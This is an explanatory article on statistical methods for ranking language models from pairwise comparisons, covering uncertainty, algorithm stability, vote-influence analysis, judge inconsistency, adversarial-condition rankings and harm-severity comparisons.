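Someone who scans a long leaderboard for clear gaps between models will find a few that are due to chance. If 20 intervals each had an independent 95% chance of containing the true score, all 20 would contain their true scores only 36% of the time.

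*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) gives each model a rank set, a range of possible places like Arena's rank spread. The best place in the range is one plus the number of models clearly better than it. The worst is the total number of models minus the number clearly worse. With enough data, there is at least a 95% chance that all the rank sets contain their models' true places at the same time.

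This joint guarantee requires stronger evidence for each pair. The method estimates each model's win rate against a randomly chosen opponent, then draws a region around the whole list of estimates that should contain the true list. It ranks one model above another only if that model's win rate is higher everywhere in the region. With 12 models, the gap between two win rates must be about 4.6 times its standard error, compared with 1.96 times for a single pair tested alone, which takes more than five times as many comparisons. Rank sets can therefore be wide, and when data are scarce they may overlap so much that the order remains largely unclear.

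None of these margins covers every source of error. The bootstrap assumes that votes are independent draws from one population, but as Huang and colleagues point out, the same person may cast several. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites earlier work showing that in some settings, bootstrap intervals for ranks contain the true rank less often than they should. If the judges share a bias, more votes narrow the interval around the wrong value.

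Models a few points apart are best treated as tied. On Arena, a five-point lead is usually within the margin of error, and few users would notice such a small difference even if it were certain.

### Which algorithm gives the steadiest ranks

The choice of algorithm also adds uncertainty. In 2023, Boubdir and colleagues studied this for Elo by simulating 1,000 votes between two models with a fixed win rate, shuffling them up to 10,000 times, and computing the ratings for each order. At a win rate of 60% or more, the better model stayed ahead. Near 50%, a single order often ranked the worse model first, especially when K was large. The average rating stabilized after about 100 shuffles.

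In another simulation, A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never met C. With K at 1, C's average rating over 100 shuffles was 1,361, above B's 1,343, because B's losses to A had lowered its rating and C's had not yet fallen as far. With K at 16, the order was correct, though B led by only eight points.

Human votes on 400 prompts gave similar results. Flan-T5-XXL, which beat the smaller Flan-T5-XL 64% to 36%, ranked higher under all settings. Two versions of the Dolly model, split 51% to 49%, swapped ranks depending on K and the order of the votes. Boubdir and colleagues advised averaging over at least 100 shuffles and using a small K for closely matched models.

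Shuffling the votes removes only the effect of their order. If a model's true win rate is 51%, it will lose most of 1,000 votes about a quarter of the time, and reordering those votes can't correct that.

Daynauth and colleagues extended the comparison to four algorithms: Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and the random walk with a fixed probability of moving to the winner, which they call a Markov chain. They used two sets of human votes. The Chatbot Arena set contains 244,978 comparisons of 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 comparisons per model. The SLAM set, from a controlled study, contains 2,858 comparisons of 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

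The first test measured how often the final ranking placed model A above B and B above C when A had won most of its comparisons with B, and B most of its comparisons with C. In the second test, the algorithms computed scores from 75% of the votes and used them to predict each model's wins in the remaining 25%. The F1 score in the table is 1 when the predicted and actual wins match for every pair.

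| Algorithm | Triples kept in order, Arena | Triples kept in order, SLAM | Prediction (F1), Arena | Prediction (F1), SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On SLAM, where every model had about the same number of comparisons, the four algorithms predicted almost equally well, and their rankings agreed closely with one another and with the plain win rate. The algorithms differed on the Arena data, where the number of comparisons per model was uneven.

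Elo's predictions were the most accurate there, but Daynauth and colleagues advise against using it. They tried 100 values of Elo's K, and its accuracy varied more than that of Glicko or the Markov chain, particularly on the small SLAM dataset. The rankings for K = 3 and K = 5 still differed after 1,000 shuffles, which casts doubt on the earlier advice that 100 shuffles were enough. They recommend Bradley-Terry for small or evenly balanced data and Glicko for large, uneven data, because Glicko's rating deviation keeps a new model from rising too far on a few wins.

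The advice against Elo is well supported, but the case for Glicko over Bradley-Terry is weaker. Daynauth and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry has a lower prediction score because it overestimates models with very lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo, with 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But a Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each model's total wins in the data it was fitted to, so a general overestimate would need another explanation.

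The test with triples is also limited by the small number of comparisons per pair. The 11 models in SLAM form 55 pairs with about 52 comparisons each, so the margin of error on each pair's win rate is about 14 percentage points. Many of the majorities that the ranking is supposed to preserve could be due to chance, and a good algorithm should sometimes rank a pair against its majority.

### Influence analysis

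A confidence interval describes how much a score would vary between random samples, while influence analysis tests whether a conclusion depends on a few particular votes. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader in an early Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes covering 64 models. Trying every possible set is impractical because there are 1.65 billion ways to remove just two votes.

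Their method begins with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes. It then takes two models, such as the leader i and the runner-up j, and estimates how much the gap between their scores would change if vote n disappeared:

change in (sᵢ − sⱼ) ≈ −(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ H⁻¹ xₙ (yₙ − pₙ).

Here yₙ is 1 if the first model in the vote won and 0 if it lost, and pₙ is its probability of winning under the fitted scores. Their difference measures how surprising the result was. The vector xₙ records which two models were compared, and eᵢ − eⱼ selects the score gap between models i and j. The matrix H measures how much information all the votes together carry about the scores, so a single vote has less effect when there are many others like it.

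The algorithm then sorts the votes by this estimate and removes those whose removal would shrink the gap most. Because the formula is approximate, the algorithm refits the scores without those votes to check whether the order changes. If it doesn't, the algorithm tries the next closest pair of models that could change the leader. The refit confirms every reported change, but the search can miss a smaller set of votes whose removal would also change the order.

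In the three-model example, the formula estimates that deleting one of A's wins over B would cut A's 72-point lead by about 20 points, while deleting one of A's wins over C would cut it by only 8. The best targets are therefore A's wins over B, and by this estimate four deletions would be enough. When the model is refitted, three deletions leave A and B exactly level, with 10 wins from 17 comparisons each, and a fourth puts B ahead. Reversing votes is more effective because each reversal takes a win from A and gives one to B, so only two are needed to put B first.

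Huang and colleagues swapped the top two models in the Arena ranking, both versions of GPT-4, by deleting only two votes. In those votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to the far weaker Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B on programming questions. Deleting three votes was enough to change the top five.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to added or reversed votes. The table shows how many changes its search needed to replace the leader in five sets of results.

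| Data | Total comparisons | Deletions | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 49,938 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |

They found a set of five deletions in the human Arena votes, while Huang and colleagues found a set of two in the same data. Both numbers are upper limits on the fewest deletions needed, because either search could have missed a smaller set.

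The top rank is much more robust on MT-Bench, a test with 80 carefully designed questions. Replacing the leader requires reversing 46 comparisons, or 1.4% of the total, compared with 0.005% on Arena. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and better questions explain the difference. The judges can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench was also fairly robust with an LLM judge, where replacing the leader required deleting 40 of 2,400 comparisons. MT-Bench also has only six models, which makes a close rival less likely.

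### When the leaders are nearly tied

A close ranking can depend on a few results even when the data are accurate, which makes these findings less alarming. If two candidates in an election finish two votes apart, for example, two ballots decide the winner even if the count is perfect. A few games can likewise change the basketball rankings, although the final scores are not in dispute.

The percentages also make the problem look bigger than it is, because most of the 57,477 votes don't involve either of the leading models. The average model took part in about 1,800. In 1,800 comparisons against equal opponents, a model's total wins would typically vary by about 21 from one sample to the next by chance, which is far more than a lead that two or five votes can erase.

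Huang and colleagues tested whether the leader's rank depends on having close rivals. When they removed every contest involving the runner-up, they had to delete 38 more contests to change the leader, up from two with the runner-up included. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, they had to delete 63.

Random changes affect a ranking much less than targeted ones. Deleting a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575, left the leader in place in 77 of 100 trials. The same test never changed the leader in the other eight data sets. The broad order of the models is also stable, and changes mainly affect the order of neighbouring models. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that 30 random changes left Kendall's tau for the whole ranking close to 1. Thirty targeted reversals lowered it only to about 0.985, which means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order.

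Confidence intervals give some protection, but less than one might hope. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also looked for changes to the votes that would put the lower of two neighbouring models ahead by more than the margins of error. On average, this took about 13 times as many votes as reversing their order alone. The average is based on the pair of neighbours in each data set that was easiest to reverse, not on the top two models. On Arena, that pair ranked 22nd and 23rd, and the number of deletions needed rose from 2 to 19.

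Huang and colleagues used Arena's rule for joint ranks and found that 29 deletions changed the set of models tied for first. This is a weaker standard, because the set can change when just one interval starts or stops overlapping another. Any rule with a sharp threshold will have such borderline cases.

For an ordinary user, the finding confirms that models ranked close together are tied. It matters more when ranking first has consequences of its own, such as publicity, because a few careless or dishonest votes can decide which model comes first.

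The choice of which models to include can affect a ranking more than individual votes do. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Arena data, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Retiring an old model can therefore reorder the remaining models if the site also discards the old model's votes.

### Getting more from fewer comparisons

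If the better model in each pair won 52% of the time, separating every pair on Arena's November leaderboard would take about 446 million direct comparisons, or 4,900 for each of the 90,951 pairs. Evaluators therefore try to collect the most informative votes. In a Bradley-Terry fit, as in Glicko, these come from even matches, which provide almost three times as much information as matches that the favourite has a 90% chance of winning. A vote also helps more when the models have few votes so far. In experiments by Oyarhoseini and colleagues, 25 well-chosen additions to the 57,477 Arena votes reduced the total uncertainty of the scores by about 1%, while random additions gave no improvement.

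Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, choose both which pairs of models to compare and which prompts to use. They rank the models with a standard sorting algorithm, which infers the results for most pairs from the results for others. Merge sort, for example, orders 46 models by comparing at most 213 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

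For each pair, the method keeps a running total for each model, which starts at 1 and works like a gambler's stake. With a bet suited to a 60% win rate, a vote for a model multiplies its total by 1.2, and a vote against it multiplies the total by 0.8. The first model whose total reaches 20 wins the comparison. If the two models were equal, each total would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can check after every vote and stop as soon as one model wins. Checking an ordinary 95% interval that often would too frequently show a difference between equal models.

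A model with a true win rate of 60% needs about 150 votes on average to reach 20, and one with 52% needs about 3,700. A test of fixed length would need somewhat more, but near-ties still take many votes. The method reduces the number further by accepting a higher risk of error for pairs that are hard to separate. It also selects prompts that a language model predicts will produce a clear preference, and weights the votes to correct for this selection.

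The method was tested on three collections of existing votes by measuring how well each ranking agreed with the pairwise results. A random order scores about 50%.

| Data | Share of votes used | Agreement, two versions of the method | Agreement, Bradley-Terry with all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, 46 models | 9.7% | 61.0% and 60.1% | 62.6% |
| PPE, 19 models | about 22% | 59.3% and 58.3% | 59.8% |
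| UltraFeedback, 17 models | 7–8% | 74.7% and 74.5% | 75.0% |

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report an average loss of less than one percentage point across all the sorting methods they tried. On the LMArena votes, the two versions of their own method lose 1.6 and 2.5 points. The full Bradley-Terry ranking is only 12.6 points better than a random order on those votes, so the two versions lose between an eighth and a fifth of that improvement.

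Most of the saving seems to come from sorting and early stopping. Choosing prompts, rather than picking them at random, reduced the number of votes needed to reach a verdict in only 57% to 59% of trials. The method ranks the models but doesn't show how far apart they are, so it suits an evaluator who needs a quick ranking better than one who needs to know which models are tied.

Prediction-powered ranking also saves human effort by combining many verdicts from an LLM judge with a few from people. Suppose an LLM judge gives a model a win rate of 58% over thousands of comparisons. On a smaller set that people have also judged, the LLM judge gives it 57% and the people give it 52%. The LLM judge's figure is five points too high on this set, so the corrected estimate is 53%. The margin of error includes the uncertainty of both the large sample and the correction.

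Chatzi and colleagues tested this on 12 models. They treated the rank sets from 6,336 human comparisons as the best available answer and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different samples. When GPT-4 was the only judge, the most likely rank differed from that answer for seven of the 12 models, including the top two. Adding 990 human comparisons, or 15 per pair of models, reduced the number to three. The rank sets from GPT-4 alone were also narrower, so they looked more certain even though they were wrong more often.

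### Pairwise rankings and average scores

If an evaluator can mark each answer separately, models can also be ranked by their average scores. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) compare this approach with pairwise ranking in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*. Their global score is a single overall mark for each model.

Average scores and pairwise comparisons can rank models differently even when every mark is correct. Suppose model A gets nine out of ten on nine prompts and zero on the tenth, while model B gets 8.5 on all ten. B has the higher average, 8.5 to 8.1, but A wins nine of the ten pairwise comparisons. Those comparisons record that A lost once, but not how badly. The average is therefore more useful to an evaluator who cares about rare but serious failures, while pairwise comparisons better show which model's answer users will usually prefer.

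A's 9–1 record is already fairly strong evidence that it wins more often. But if the pattern continued, the evaluator would need about 175 prompts to be confident that B has the higher average, because B's lead depends on A's occasional zeros.

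## Finding inconsistent behaviour: cycles and rank changes between conditions

A score combines all of a model's results, so it hides differences in how the model behaves across situations. These differences can appear as comparisons that no single ranking fits, or as a change in rank when the prompts change. Neither proves that a model is inconsistent, because an erratic judge or chance can produce the same pattern.

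### The part of the results that no order fits

In the three-model example, A beat B 7–3, B beat C 7–3 and A beat C 6–4. HodgeRank's scores were about 0.42 for A, 0 for B and −0.42 for C. For each pair, Jiang and colleagues then subtract the gap between the two scores from the measured lead in log-odds. The table follows the loop from A to B to C and back to A.

| Pair | Measured lead | Gap between fitted scores | Remainder |
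|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| B over C | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| C over A | −0.41 | −0.84 | 0.43 |

The remainder is the same for every pair. It is the cyclic part of the results, in which A leads B, B leads C and C leads A by equal amounts. An evaluator can also find it without fitting scores, by adding the measured leads around the loop and dividing by three. The sum of the leads would be zero if they were exact differences between scores, but here it is 1.29.

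The squared log-odds for the three pairs total 1.60. The fitted scores account for 1.05 of this and the cyclic part for 0.55, or about 35%. If C had beaten A 7–3 instead, the three models would form a cycle, all the fitted scores would be zero, and 100% of the squared log-odds would be cyclic.

The original results have a large cyclic part but contain no cycle, since the order A, B, C agrees with the majority in every pair. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) calls win probabilities that are compatible with an overall order in this way "stochastically transitive". For scores to fit exactly, A's lead over C must also equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. A large cyclic part therefore means that scores describe the data badly, but only a real cycle rules out every order that agrees with all the majorities.

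With so few comparisons, the 35% could easily be due to chance. The sum of 1.29 has a 95% margin of error of about 2.3, so the true sum could well be zero. If the models kept winning at the same rates, an evaluator would need about 32 comparisons per pair to rule out a true sum of zero.

Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, test the ordered part instead. They calculate the share of the squared leads that the scores reproduce, then repeatedly assign each result a random direction and count how often the share is at least as large. In one of their examples, 16 comparisons of five objects all agree with one order, and the share is 86%. Only 28 of the 65,536 possible patterns of directions give a share at least that large. When the results for the same pairs form loops, the share falls to 6%, and 90% of the patterns give at least that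 share.

When this test is applied to the 30 separate comparisons of A, B and C, random directions would fit an order equally well about a third of the time, so the example is too small to establish that the models have an order. Luo and Liu point out that such a result leaves open whether an order exists.

If some pairs of models have not been compared, a cycle may involve more than three models. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, and no one has compared A with C or B with D. There is no triangle to check, but the scores still can't fully account for the results. Jiang and colleagues separate these longer cycles from cycles within triangles. If most of the inconsistency is within triangles, the order of neighbouring models is unreliable, but the broad order may still hold.

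When a judge has compared every pair of models once without ties, the number of cyclic triples is the total number of triples minus the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over the models, where w is a model's number of wins. For example, if five models win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, two of the ten triples are cyclic. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would make a quarter of all triples cyclic on average.

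### Three possible causes and how to test for them

A cycle that is too strong to be chance can come from the judge, from variation in a model's answers, or from the models being good at different things. In the last case, the judge and the models can all be perfectly consistent, as in this example with one prompt from each of three categories.

| Prompt | Best answer | Second | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
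| Programming | A | B | C |
| Translation | B | C | A |
| Medical advice | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B on two of three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. This is the Condorcet paradox from elections, in which every voter has a clear order of preference but the majority preferences form a cycle. Jiang and colleagues cite it as a reason not to treat every cycle as an error.

An evaluator can separate the three causes by changing one thing at a time.

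| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The judge contradicts itself | Repeat the judgement on the same outputs | Verdicts change, or outputs for a single prompt form a cycle |
| A model's answers vary | Generate new outputs for the same prompts | Verdicts change more than when the judge sees the same outputs again |
| Models have different strengths | Fit a ranking to each category of prompts | The orders differ between categories, and the cycle disappears within them |

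The first test repeats the judgement, because variation in the judge affects the other two tests. A judge can give the same verdicts every time and still be inconsistent, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) therefore measured both the cycles within one run and the agreement (Kendall's tau) between the rankings from two runs. Three small language models compared homeless households or emergency patients in pairs and decided who should have priority. On all four datasets, a Llama model produced the fewest cycles and a Qwen model produced the most stable ranking. The Qwen model also produced the most cycles on three of the datasets.

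Each full run covered a random 40% of the pairs, so some of the difference between runs came from the choice of pairs. The distinction between cycles and rank changes still matters, because a judge that picked a random order before each run and stuck to it would never produce a cycle, but its ranking would change from run to run.

A lack of cycles doesn't make a judge accurate either. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposed using transitivity, the absence of cycles, to measure how good an LLM judge is. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly transitive, even if the longer answers were wrong.

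**Generating new outputs.** Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a prompt well once and badly the next time. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict 95% of the time when shown the same two outputs again, but model A beats model B in only 60% of comparisons when both generate new answers. Most of the variation in verdicts then comes from the models. To find out which model is responsible, the evaluator can keep B's answer fixed and generate new ones only from A, then do the reverse.

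Two models' answers can also differ by chance, because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each at random from a list of probabilities. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, use the same random numbers for every model. Identical models then write identical answers, and similar models often do too. Each model still gives every answer as often as before, but the method changes which answers are compared with each other. On tests with known answers, the method reduced the number of samples needed to compare two models by up to 75%.

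In pairwise comparisons, it can even change the ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with two prompts, each with one better and one worse answer.

| Model | Chance of the better answer, prompt 1 | Chance of the better answer, prompt 2 | Win rate, separate random numbers | Win rate, shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 100% | 15.45% | 5.25% |
| Y | 48% | 90% | 15.68% | 2.25% |
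| Z | 50% | 89% | 16.23% | 3.00% |

X ranks last with separate random numbers and first with shared ones. This reversal depends on the win rates giving no credit for ties, which occur when models give the same answer and are more common with shared random numbers. If each tie counts as half a win, both methods rank X first, Z second and Y third.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also tested six Llama models on 500 questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. An 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed version of it tied for first place when the models used separate random numbers, but the original ranked first alone when they used shared ones, with a win rate of 36.7% against 35.6%. The method works best for similar models like these. It requires control over how each model draws its tokens, and the models must use the same set of tokens.

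**Fitting rankings by category.** A separate Bradley-Terry fit for each category shows whether a model's position depends on the type of prompt, as GPT-4's lead over Llama-2-70b-chat did. Each fit is less precise than the overall ranking because it uses fewer comparisons. If an evaluator divides the comparisons equally among ten categories, the margins of error within each are about three times as wide as for the full set.

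Topic labels may also group prompts poorly, because a mathematics question can require anything from recall to a long proof. *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (Wu, Silwal and Zhang, 2026) groups prompts by both their meaning and the results of comparisons on them. A prompt can belong partly to several groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. On new prompts, the resulting rankings fitted the comparison results better than rankings based on human topic labels, by an average of 17.64 percentage points on the paper's measure of quality.

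Much of this advantage seems to come from using the result of one comparison on each new prompt to predict the others. On one of the three benchmarks, the method improved ranking quality by 26% with that result and by 12% without it. Testing the groups on new prompts is the important safeguard for an evaluator, since groups chosen to fit past results will partly reflect chance.

### Cycles measured with LLM judges

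Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) counted cycles in an LLM judge's preferences on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged its preferences to reduce position bias. The table shows the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences among three models were inconsistent.

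| Differences between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps throughout | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Top model well ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Top two close, third well behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

The cycles come from the judge, not from varying answers or different strengths across prompts, because the answers were fixed in advance and each cycle concerned a single instruction. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles at close to the 25% rate that coin tosses would give, and this rate barely depended on how different the models were. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles mainly when the models were close. Some of its cycles occurred on instructions where the order of the answers never changed its preference, so position bias was only part of the cause.

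These contradictions mostly cancelled out over many instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the overall win rates of 20 models contained no cycles, but they still had a small cyclic part. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the models tested, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Scores would predict the same 68% win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual rate was 72%.

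AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rates against one fixed baseline model, and the ranking depended heavily on the choice of baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. With a correction for answer length, this raised Kendall's tau from 0.82 to 0.86, so the two rankings disagreed on 13 of the 190 pairs of models instead of 17.

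Cycles can also arise when the judgements on each question are consistent. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) used data in which LLM judges had scored each answer separately, so the scores on any one question always gave a consistent order, possibly with ties. But when Liu and colleagues combined five questions at a time for groups of seven similar models, 34.7% of the 3,600 resulting sets of comparisons contained a cycle. These cycles may occur because the models have different strengths. They may also be due to noise, since with five questions a single unusual answer can reverse the majority between two close models.

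An evaluator can try to reduce inconsistency before fitting the scores. In their work on prompt perturbation, Huang and colleagues had 20 models answer the 80 MT-Bench questions, each of which GPT-5.2 had paraphrased four times. The judge compared all 190 pairs of models on all five versions of each question. Each version gave one comparison graph, so each of the eight question categories had 50. Huang and colleagues kept the 25 graphs in each category with the fewest cycles of three or four models, and ranked the models using samples of 20 of those graphs.

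The distance from Arena's ranking ranges from 0 for the same order to 1 for the reverse. Filtering reduced the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056 with GPT-5 as the judge, and from 0.083 to 0.070 with Prometheus, an open judge model. It helped in only five of the eight categories for each judge.

This filter suits an evaluator who wants a single overall ranking, but not an evaluator looking for inconsistent behaviour, because the discarded graphs may include the questions on which models have unusual strengths or failures. Huang and colleagues warn that fewer cycles don't always mean a more accurate ranking, since a biased judge can be entirely consistent.

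They also count some patterns with ties as inconsistent, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. That pattern can be reasonable, because a judge may miss the small differences between A and B and between B and C, but notice the larger difference between A and C.

### Comparing standard and adversarial conditions

To test whether adversarial prompts change the models' order, an evaluator fits one ranking to comparisons on standard prompts and another to comparisons on adversarial prompts. The models, judge, criterion and algorithm should be the same in both. Kendall's tau then measures how well the two orders agree, and each model's change of rank shows where they differ.

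Suppose three models receive these scores in Elo points. In both fits, the algorithm sets the average to 1,000.

| Model | Standard score | Rank | Adversarial score | Rank | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,060 | 1 | 1,010 | 2 | −50 |
| B | 1,010 | 2 | 1,040 | 1 | +30 |
| C | 930 | 3 | 950 | 3 | +20 |

The rankings agree on two of the three pairs, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A went from 50 points ahead of B to 30 behind under attack, so it lost 80 points relative to B. We can't conclude that A itself got worse by 50 points and B improved by 30, because each fit determines the scores only up to a constant, and setting both averages to 1,000 hides any change that affects all the models equally.

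Shared reference outputs can provide the missing information. Suppose the judge picks the output with the less serious error, and also compares the models' outputs with a fixed collection of flawed texts. The evaluator sets this collection's score at 1,000 in both fits. If A beats the references 85% of the time on standard prompts, its standard score is 1,301. The next table shows two possible results on adversarial prompts, both with the same gaps between the models as before.

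| Model | Standard score | Adversarial score if A beats the references 60% of the time | Adversarial score if A beats them 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,301 | 1,070 (−231) | 1,382 (+81) |
| B | 1,251 | 1,100 (−151) | 1,412 (+161) |
| C | 1,171 | 1,010 (−161) | 1,322 (+151) |

Without the references, the two cases look identical. In the first, every model did worse on the adversarial prompts, including B, which had seemed to gain 30 points. In the second, every model did better on them.

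The references must have the same meaning in both sets. If a reference model answers every prompt afresh, adversarial prompts may make its answers worse too. Fixed texts avoid this, but the judge then needs a criterion that makes sense across prompts, such as which text contains the more serious error. Helpfulness is unsuitable because the judge can't sensibly compare how helpful two replies are when they answer different requests.

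The references should also vary in quality, because a model that beats all of them has no finite score relative to them. Liu and colleagues, who proposed transitivity as a test of judges, use a similar set of anchors within a single evaluation. Their method ranks a sample of texts to serve as anchors, then places each new text by comparing it with the middle anchor and repeating this in the half where it belongs.

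Even relative changes in points can be misleading. If adversarial outputs are harder for the judge to tell apart, its verdicts become more random and all the gaps shrink, although the order may stay the same. Ranks are less sensitive to this, but tiny differences in score can change them. In the example, if A and B were compared 100 times in each condition and the evaluator used only those results, the 80-point relative change would have a margin of error of about 96 points. About 150 comparisons per condition would be enough to distinguish the change from zero.

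Kendall's tau also needs a baseline, because two rankings from the same kind of prompt won't agree perfectly. The evaluator can draw two separate random sets of standard prompts, each as large as the adversarial set, and compare the rankings they produce. If tau between such sets is usually about 0.85, a tau of 0.82 between conditions is little evidence that adversarial prompts change the ranking, while a tau of 0.33 is much stronger evidence. With only three models, however, swapping two adjacent models lowers tau from 1 to 0.33.

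A fall in rank that exceeds these margins shows that a model's advantage over particular rivals doesn't carry over to the adversarial prompts, but not why. If the standard prompts are mostly about writing and the adversarial ones mostly about chemistry, a model that is weak in chemistry will fall even if the adversarial wording has no effect on it. Matching each adversarial prompt with an ordinary one on the same topic rules out this explanation. A will also tend to rank lower if the evaluator tried many prompts on it and kept those that made it fail than if the prompts were chosen without reference to any model.

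An unchanged rank can be just as misleading. If every model produces harmful output far more often under adversarial conditions but their order stays the same, tau is still 1. The evaluator should therefore report each model's attack success rate alongside its rank, using the same prompts and definition of harmful output for every model.

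## Ranking outputs by how harmful they are

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm. Paid workers talked to a language model that offered two replies at each turn. In one set of conversations, they asked for ordinary help, such as editing a document, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour (known as red-teaming) and chose the more harmful reply. The workers mostly decided for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful.

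Harmlessness and helpfulness often conflict, since a refusal may be the safest reply but also the least useful. Bai and colleagues trained preference models, which learn to predict the reply that people would choose. A model trained mainly on one criterion did much worse than chance on the other.

Bai and colleagues also turned workers' choices into Elo scores, with one scale for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. It was far easier to elicit harmful replies from models trained only to be helpful than from models trained on both criteria. But the red-teaming data were collected for training and are a poor guide to how often a model gives harmful replies, because workers kept choosing the worse reply. This made the conversations deteriorate, so the later comparisons show how models behave when a conversation has already gone wrong.

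### The procedure

To rank models by harmfulness, an evaluator gives them all the same adversarial prompts and collects their outputs. A judge sees a prompt with two outputs, in random order and without the models' names, and decides which is more harmful or declares a tie. The judge needs the prompt because an answer such as "Yes, about twice as much" could be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. The ranking algorithms are the same as for any other criterion, but the more harmful output "wins" each comparison, so the evaluator has to reverse the scores if a high score should mean a safer model.

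The same procedure can rank individual outputs instead of models. Each output gets its own score, and the judge can compare outputs from different prompts, such as a fraudulent invoice and instructions for stalking someone.

### What comparisons add to the attack success rate

Attack success rate counts a vague harmful answer the same as a dangerous one. If models A and B both produce harmful output on the same 100 of 200 prompts, each has a rate of 50%. But the judge might find B's output more harmful on 90 of those 100 prompts, because B gives usable instructions and A gives only generalities. That 90% win rate corresponds to a gap of 382 Elo points.

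Harmful outputs can differ in kind as well as in severity. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of harassment in which one model produced step-by-step instructions, another used hostile imagery, and a third invented realistic personal details. An attack success rate would count all three equally as failures. The paper also cites earlier work that found many apparently successful attacks produced made-up information that nobody could use.

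Comparisons on shared prompts add much less when failures are rare. If model A answers and model B refuses, A's output is judged more harmful whether it is dangerous or only a vague lapse. Severity affects the verdict only when both models fail on the same prompt. If they fail independently on 5% and 10% of prompts, both fail on about 1 prompt in 200. The ranking then orders the models almost exactly as their attack success rates would.

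An evaluator can compare severity by comparing only harmful outputs, but the resulting ranking ignores how often each model fails. Suppose model A fails on 10 of 1,000 prompts, always dangerously, and model B fails on 500, always mildly. A judge who sees only the harmful outputs will rate A's as worse every time. If the judge instead compares the models on all 1,000 prompts, and their failures are independent, B's output is worse on 495 prompts and A's on 10, which reverses the ranking even though both rankings are correct.

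### How well a judge's comparisons agree with a harm score

Ma and colleagues studied only harmful outputs, more than 80,000 from 23 models, and measured harmfulness in two ways. StrongREJECT, an automatic scorer, grades each output separately on a scale from 0 to 1. The other measure is a win rate from an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini. For each model and category of harm, the judge compares ten outputs with those of three other models and picks the more harmful one each time.

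The two measures have a correlation of 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Two measures with that correlation typically rank about 64% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated measures. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.7 if each of the 23 models counts as one data point.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Ten outputs against three opponents give about 30 comparisons per category, so the margin of error on each win rate is about 18 percentage points. A plain win rate also depends on which three opponents a model faced, and a Bradley-Terry fit would correct for this. The two measures may also reflect different aspects of harm, and neither necessarily matches what people would consider harmful.

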